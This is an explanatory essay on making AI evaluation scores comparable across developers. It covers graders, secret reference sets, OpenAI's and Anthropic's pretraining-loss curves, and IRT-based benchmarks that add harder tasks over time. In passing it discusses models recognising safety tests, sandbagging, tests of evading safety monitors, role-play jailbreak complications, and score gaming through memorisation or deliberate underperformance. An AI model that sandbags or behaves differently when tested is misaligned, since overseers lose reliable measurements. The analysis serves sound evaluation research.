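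Shared reference tasks could be affected more than other tests when models recognise that they are being tested. School test makers disguise shared questions so that pupils do not treat them differently, but a model may recognise a safety scenario as a test even if it has never seen it. UK AISI built a tool that makes tests look more like real use. Three Anthropic models could not reliably distinguish real tasks passed through the tool from the original records, but the scenarios designed to test safety remained somewhat recognisable.

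### Safety scores that could be linked

Tests that give every system the same prompts and use the same grader are the best candidates for a shared scale. Developers would record which safeguards were on. They could then run a few reference models in each set-up, as for capability scores, and check whether the set-ups shift the scores of different model families by similar amounts. The results from *SafetyRepro* suggest that the agreement would have to cover prompt templates and scoring methods.

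Differences between graders are easier to measure than differences between harnesses, because evaluators can save a model's answers and grade them again. Suppose developer A's grader flags 6% of a set of saved answers and developer B's flags 4% of the same set. The difference must come from the graders. The developers could work out a correction from a large set of such answers, but they would need to check it separately for each model family, and OpenAI's grader would have failed that check in 2025.

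Rare failures limit how precisely safety scores can be compared. A system that fails on 0.1% of 12,000 prompts produces about 12 violating answers, and chance alone would typically change that number by three or four. Even with perfect graders, the ratio between two such systems' failure rates would be uncertain by about 40%. A link would work better for systems that fail more often, which are usually not frontier systems.

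Scores from attacks are comparable when one tester uses the same toolkit and budget on every model, as FAR.AI did. Converting them to another toolkit or budget is much less promising, because the most effective attack differs from model to model. Tests with attacks tailored to each model have no shared tasks to anchor a conversion. Tests of sandbagging and similar tendencies may have shared tasks, but nobody can yet tell how much of the difference between two models' scores comes from one recognising the test more often. Evaluators can still publish such results side by side, stating the attacker, budget and safeguards for each.

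## Keeping a shared reference set secret, hard enough and agreed

Comparisons of capability and of safety both work best when every developer runs the same tasks. A developer needs a copy of the tasks to run them in its own harness, and it can then train on that copy. A language model trained on the tasks can memorise them, and its score is then a poor guide to how it would do on similar tasks. Print shops can use test charts that anyone can buy, because a printer cannot memorise a chart.

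Developers can train a model on benchmark questions by accident, because people copy the questions onto web pages and developers collect web pages as training text. A leaked reference set would do more damage than an ordinary leaked benchmark, since analysts would use the reference scores to convert all the others.

### Who has to trust whom

Evaluators can publish a set, keep it unpublished but send it to models that developers host, or run it only on machines they control. Each option requires a different kind of trust:

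| Type of set | Who can see the tasks | Who has to trust whom |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Everyone | Readers trust every developer to keep the tasks out of training |
| Semi-private | The evaluator, and each developer whose servers run a tested model | The evaluator and rival developers trust each developer not to save the tasks |
| Evaluator-held | Only the evaluator | Developers trust the evaluator with their models, and everyone trusts its choice of tasks and its scoring |

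Outsiders can find the mistakes in a public set. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, about 6.5% of MMLU's questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%. In a secret set, similar errors could go unnoticed for years.

Every test on a semi-private set sends the tasks to a developer's servers. The evaluator can withhold the answers, but a developer that saved the tasks could work them out itself, and this risk grows with each company tested.

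An evaluator-held set is easiest to use with open-weight models. CAISI could run DeepSeek V4 Pro on its own servers because anyone can download it. Developers of closed models would have to hand over their weights or let evaluators work inside the company. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan for evaluators from several outside organisations to work inside the company, with about the same access to internal systems and data as its own risk assessors. They could bring a sealed set of tasks, although the tasks would still run on Anthropic's machines.

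A shared reference set is supposed to show how each developer's own harness affects scores, so the evaluator needs the harness as well as the model. Evaluators can use harnesses that developers release, such as Claude Code, but they need the developer's cooperation to use a private one.

Evaluators can also look for leaks by mixing old tasks with new ones of the same difficulty. Suppose a model solves 85% of 200 old tasks and 70% of 200 new ones. The standard error of the difference is about 4 points, so a 15-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance. With 50 tasks of each kind, the standard error would be about 8 points, and the same gap would be only weak evidence of a leak.

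### Two loss curves

In November and December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published a different kind of measurement, *pretraining loss*, which each company measured on its own data. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, before reinforcement learning teaches it to solve problems and behave as an assistant.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The evaluator gives the model "I really like" and notes the probability it assigned to "chocolate", then does the same for every other token. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms:

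loss = −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and N is the number of tokens. If the model gave probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.05 to three tokens, the loss is (0.69 + 1.61 + 3.00) / 3 = 1.77. *Perplexity* is e raised to the power of the loss, or 5.8 in this example. This means the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 5.8 equally likely tokens. Loss is also called log-perplexity, and a lower value is better.

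Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed the measure on 22 November. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argues that developers should use it to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards. He thinks the intelligence of modern AI comes mostly from training a predictor on a very large body of data, and that the other methods mainly make use of it, so progress in prediction should be a good guide to progress in AI.

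He published the losses of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed set of data from the company's codebase, which OpenAI had kept out of training. OpenAI had used such data before. According to the software company Weights & Biases, the team behind GPT-4.5 preferred held-out internal code to public benchmarks because benchmark questions, or close variants, often appear in training data.

The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70. A loss of 0.99 means the model gave the correct next token a typical probability of 37%, and a loss of 0.76 means 47%.

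Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Pachocki wants developers to promise not to cross common limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements", until they understand their models better and have better tools for monitoring them. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, endorsed the measure on 30 November. They call it the company's "closest approximation of model IQ" in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026).

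Loss is attractive as a common measure because calculating it takes no tools, agent loop or grader, and so doesn't need most of the harness. It also captures improvements that a limit on computing power would miss. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) quotes an Anthropic co-founder as saying that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, which is less than people tend to assume.

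Anthropic replied on 4 December with its own curve, which runs from Claude 1 in 2023 to three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool, for example in forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But each company used its own data and units, so readers can compare only the shapes of the two curves, not their heights.

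### Similar loss, different ability

Kaplan, who is Anthropic's chief science officer, objects to loss as the basis for a limit because it leaves out reinforcement learning. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives his examples, which combine OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
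|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable. Similarly, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly the same loss but score 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that a low loss tends to guarantee a certain level of capability, but a high loss does not rule out much higher capability.

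He also argues that the measure is easy to game and that a limit on it would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems. Lorica (2026), summarising the exchange in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that a developer held at the limit could also use the time to find better training methods.

The examples are a strong argument against using loss alone, but they are weaker evidence about how well loss predicts the strength of a new base model (a model fresh from pretraining), because GPT-4o, o1 and o3 probably share nearly the same base and differ mainly in later training. Pachocki also asked for limits based on "other measurements" as well as perplexity, so the two positions are closer than they first appear. Kaplan would add a capability score taken after all training, direct tests of whether a model can evade safety monitors,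 and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. The capability score would be subject to the harness effects that loss avoids.

Loss and the capability indexes also show different recent rates of progress. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. The Epoch Capabilities Index and the MCI show no such break. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), researchers at METR suggest that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, which could explain the mismatch. METR presents this as a hypothesis, checked less thoroughly than its usual research.

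The break could also be partly an artefact. The philosopher Toby Ord raised that possibility, and OpenAI acknowledges that its held-out set is small. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts that an artefact explains the break, but notes that OpenAI changed its tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The published figures may not correct for this. That change came too early to explain a break in 2026, but it could distort comparisons with the oldest models.

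### What a common text would fix

If every developer measured loss on the same text, differences in the data would not affect the comparison. The tokenisers would still differ, but simple arithmetic can correct for that, as it can for Llama-2-7B's two perplexity figures. Suppose one model's tokeniser splits a 4,000-character text into 1,000 tokens, and the model has a loss of 0.90 per token. A second model's tokeniser splits the same text into 900 tokens, and that model has a loss of 1.00 per token. The second model looks worse by more than the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but both models have a total loss of 900, or 0.225 per character.

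Developers would have to settle formatting by agreement rather than with a formula. They would need to agree on how much earlier text the model sees, because a model predicts line 500 of a program better if it has read the first 499 lines. They would also need to agree on whether to keep file names and other labels, since some models will have trained on code laid out with them. An agent's harness involves far more choices than this.

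The choice of text could still favour one developer. A model trained on a lot of Python will do well on a text that is mostly Python. Recent company code is also a problem because models now write much of it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company was merging in May 2026. Claude would probably predict that code better than a rival's model would, partly because Claude wrote it.

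Loss is also very sensitive to leaks. If a model with a loss of 0.80 memorises a typical 2% of the text, its loss on that part drops to almost nothing and its average falls to 0.784. By Cotra and Denain's figures, that drop of 0.016 equals almost nine months of progress at the earlier pace, or about five weeks at the 2026 pace.

A text that must stay secret to be useful is hard to share. OpenAI is unlikely to give its code to Anthropic, and doing so would make the code less secret. An outside evaluator could hold a common text, but would need access to models from before reinforcement learning, which leading developers seldom release. The evaluator would therefore have to work inside each company or trust the company to run its models on the text and then delete it. Kaplan's proposal that outside auditors verify such measurements inside the labs would fit the first arrangement.

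The companies could instead relate their curves without showing each other any text. Each would run the same open-weight base models on its own held-out data and publish the losses. Suppose three such models have losses of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85 on OpenAI's data and 1.30, 1.20 and 1.10 on Anthropic's. Each drop of 0.05 on OpenAI's data then matches a drop of 0.10 on Anthropic's, so a loss of 0.80 on OpenAI's data corresponds to about 1.00 on Anthropic's. This method is linking through common test-takers, and it has the same weaknesses here as elsewhere. Each company's models may be unusually good at predicting that company's own style of code, and the strongest models would fall outside the range of the open ones. An auditor would also have to confirm that the companies ran the reference models properly.

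Loss values do not always need to be comparable between companies. Thezvi thinks the path of loss within one company's models matters most at first, and that path is enough to show whether the company is speeding up. But a limit that applies to every company needs a common scale. The same model has a higher loss on data that are harder to predict, so a company that measured loss on such data could build a stronger model before it reached a limit of 0.70.

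No text would remove the problem of later training. Even an ideal shared text would put GPT-4o and o3 at almost the same point.

### Tests that models outgrow

A secret set can still become useless when models solve nearly everything in it. On MMLU, a typical case, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025, close to the highest score its faulty questions allow. Companies then largely stopped reporting MMLU scores. SWE-bench scores rose, by Anthropic's account, from low single digits to nearly full marks in two years, and CORE-Bench scores rose from about 20% to nearly full marks in fifteen months.

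In the one-parameter model from item response theory (IRT), the information that an attempt at a task gives about an AI model's ability is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance of success. This product is 0.25 for a task the AI model solves half the time and 0.0196 for one it solves 98% of the time, so an evaluator would need about 13 times as many of the easier tasks to measure its ability as precisely.

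METR's time horizons have reached the same limit. METR found that Claude Mythos Preview could work for "at least" 16 hours, near the upper end of what METR could measure without new tasks. This is a lower bound, so it cannot show how far Mythos Preview is ahead of another model that also reaches 16 hours.

Anthropic estimates that these horizons have recently doubled roughly every four months. At that pace they grow eightfold in a year, so a test that can measure horizons only up to 16 hours would need tasks of up to 128 hours to last another year. One such task would take someone more than three weeks of full-time work. METR would have to pay several people to do each task or rely on estimates, which would weaken the main advantage of its scale.

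*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the capabilities relevant to AI R&D as getting harder to measure. METR updated its tests in November 2026. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the new version adds more open-ended tasks and some that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones. One of the new tasks is to design new evaluations. METR's staff judged none of the models' results useful, so people will probably have to keep writing the hardest tests for some time.

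Pretraining loss should become outdated more slowly, because it has no equivalent of full marks. The unpredictability of the text itself sets a minimum loss, but nobody knows exactly what that minimum is.

### Adding harder tasks to an old scale

Replacing a reference set that has become too easy would normally break the link with earlier scores. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (Wang, Yu and Zhang, 2026) proposes a way to add harder tasks while keeping the old scale. The method, Dynamic Boundary Evaluation, is named after the boundary at which a model passes a task about half the time.

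Nine reference models each attempt every candidate task 40 times. The repeated attempts help distinguish an unlucky answer from a task that is unusually hard for a particular model. A task stays in the set if at least one of the nine models passes it between 20% and 80% of the time. The one-parameter IRT model then assigns a difficulty to each remaining task, and these tasks anchor the scale.

A new model answers a subset of the anchors, chosen to be as informative as possible about its ability. The anchors' difficulties stay fixed, so the calculation estimates only the new model's ability. Earlier models' scores therefore don't change, unlike in an update of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

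If the new model is too strong for the anchors, a search program makes harder tasks. It takes a simple request and adds complications, such as a strict length limit on a piece of writing or a role-play story around a harmful request. The program tries each combination on the new model and gives it a reward:

reward = 1 − 2 |p − 0.5|

A task that the model passes half the time earns a reward of 1, and one that it passes 90% of the time earns 0.2. The program learns which requests and complications earn high rewards and tries similar ones more often. The nine reference models then also attempt the new tasks, which places those tasks on the old scale.

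Wang and colleagues built separate scales for four abilities: refusing harmful requests, not refusing harmless ones, following detailed instructions, and resisting pressure from a user to change a correct answer. The method therefore works for some safety tests as well as capability tests, but it does not combine the results into one score.

It could also help with secrecy. For harmful requests alone, Wang and colleagues have 875 basic requests and 397 complications, and there are about ten million ways to choose three of the complications. An evaluator could replace leaked tasks, or give each developer different tasks of known difficulty. A developer could still train its model on the complications. That would make the model safer if they include most of the methods real attackers use. Otherwise, the score would rise by more than safety does.

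The reference panel limits how far the scale can extend. Suppose the search finds a task that a new model passes half the time, and the new model is 3 units more able than the strongest reference model. That reference model should pass the task 4.7% of the time, or about twice in 40 attempts. The standard error of the task's difficulty, estimated from that model alone, would be about 0.7 units, and the weaker reference models would add little information. Using many new tasks would reduce this error, but the result would also depend on the IRT curve being accurate for tasks that the reference models almost never pass, and their results provide hardly any evidence of that. The panel will need stronger models from time to time, tested together with the old ones while the old ones are still available.

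The anchors also keep their difficulties only in the harness that the panel used.

### Why a false profile is less tempting

Colour management has needed little of this upkeep. The 1931 standard observer still defines the profile connection space because human colour vision has not changed. The space covers every colour that people can see, so even a better screen cannot show a colour outside it.

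Device makers also gain little from a false profile. Suppose the maker of an ordinary sRGB screen supplied a profile that listed the more vivid red of a Display P3 screen. Software displaying sRGB red would then send (234, 51, 35) instead of (255, 0, 0), and the red would look dull. The maker might exaggerate in its advertising, but a false profile would spoil its customers' pictures. Anyone with a measuring instrument could also prove the profile wrong.

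An inflated reference score has no such effect on the product. A model that has memorised the reference tasks works as well as it did before, and customers may not discover for months that a rival is better. Meanwhile, the developer gets a higher ranking. Outsiders who suspect a false score can't check it without the tasks, the model and the harness.

A developer close to a limit like those OpenAI proposes would want its model to look weaker rather than stronger. It could format the text in a way the model handles poorly, or keep the loss just above the limit and get the remaining improvement from reinforcement learning. If one set were used both to advertise models and to restrain them, developers would have reasons to push scores in either direction, so an outsider would need to check for poor elicitation as well as contamination. OpenAI's post of 30 November does not settle who would verify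 compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the limits.
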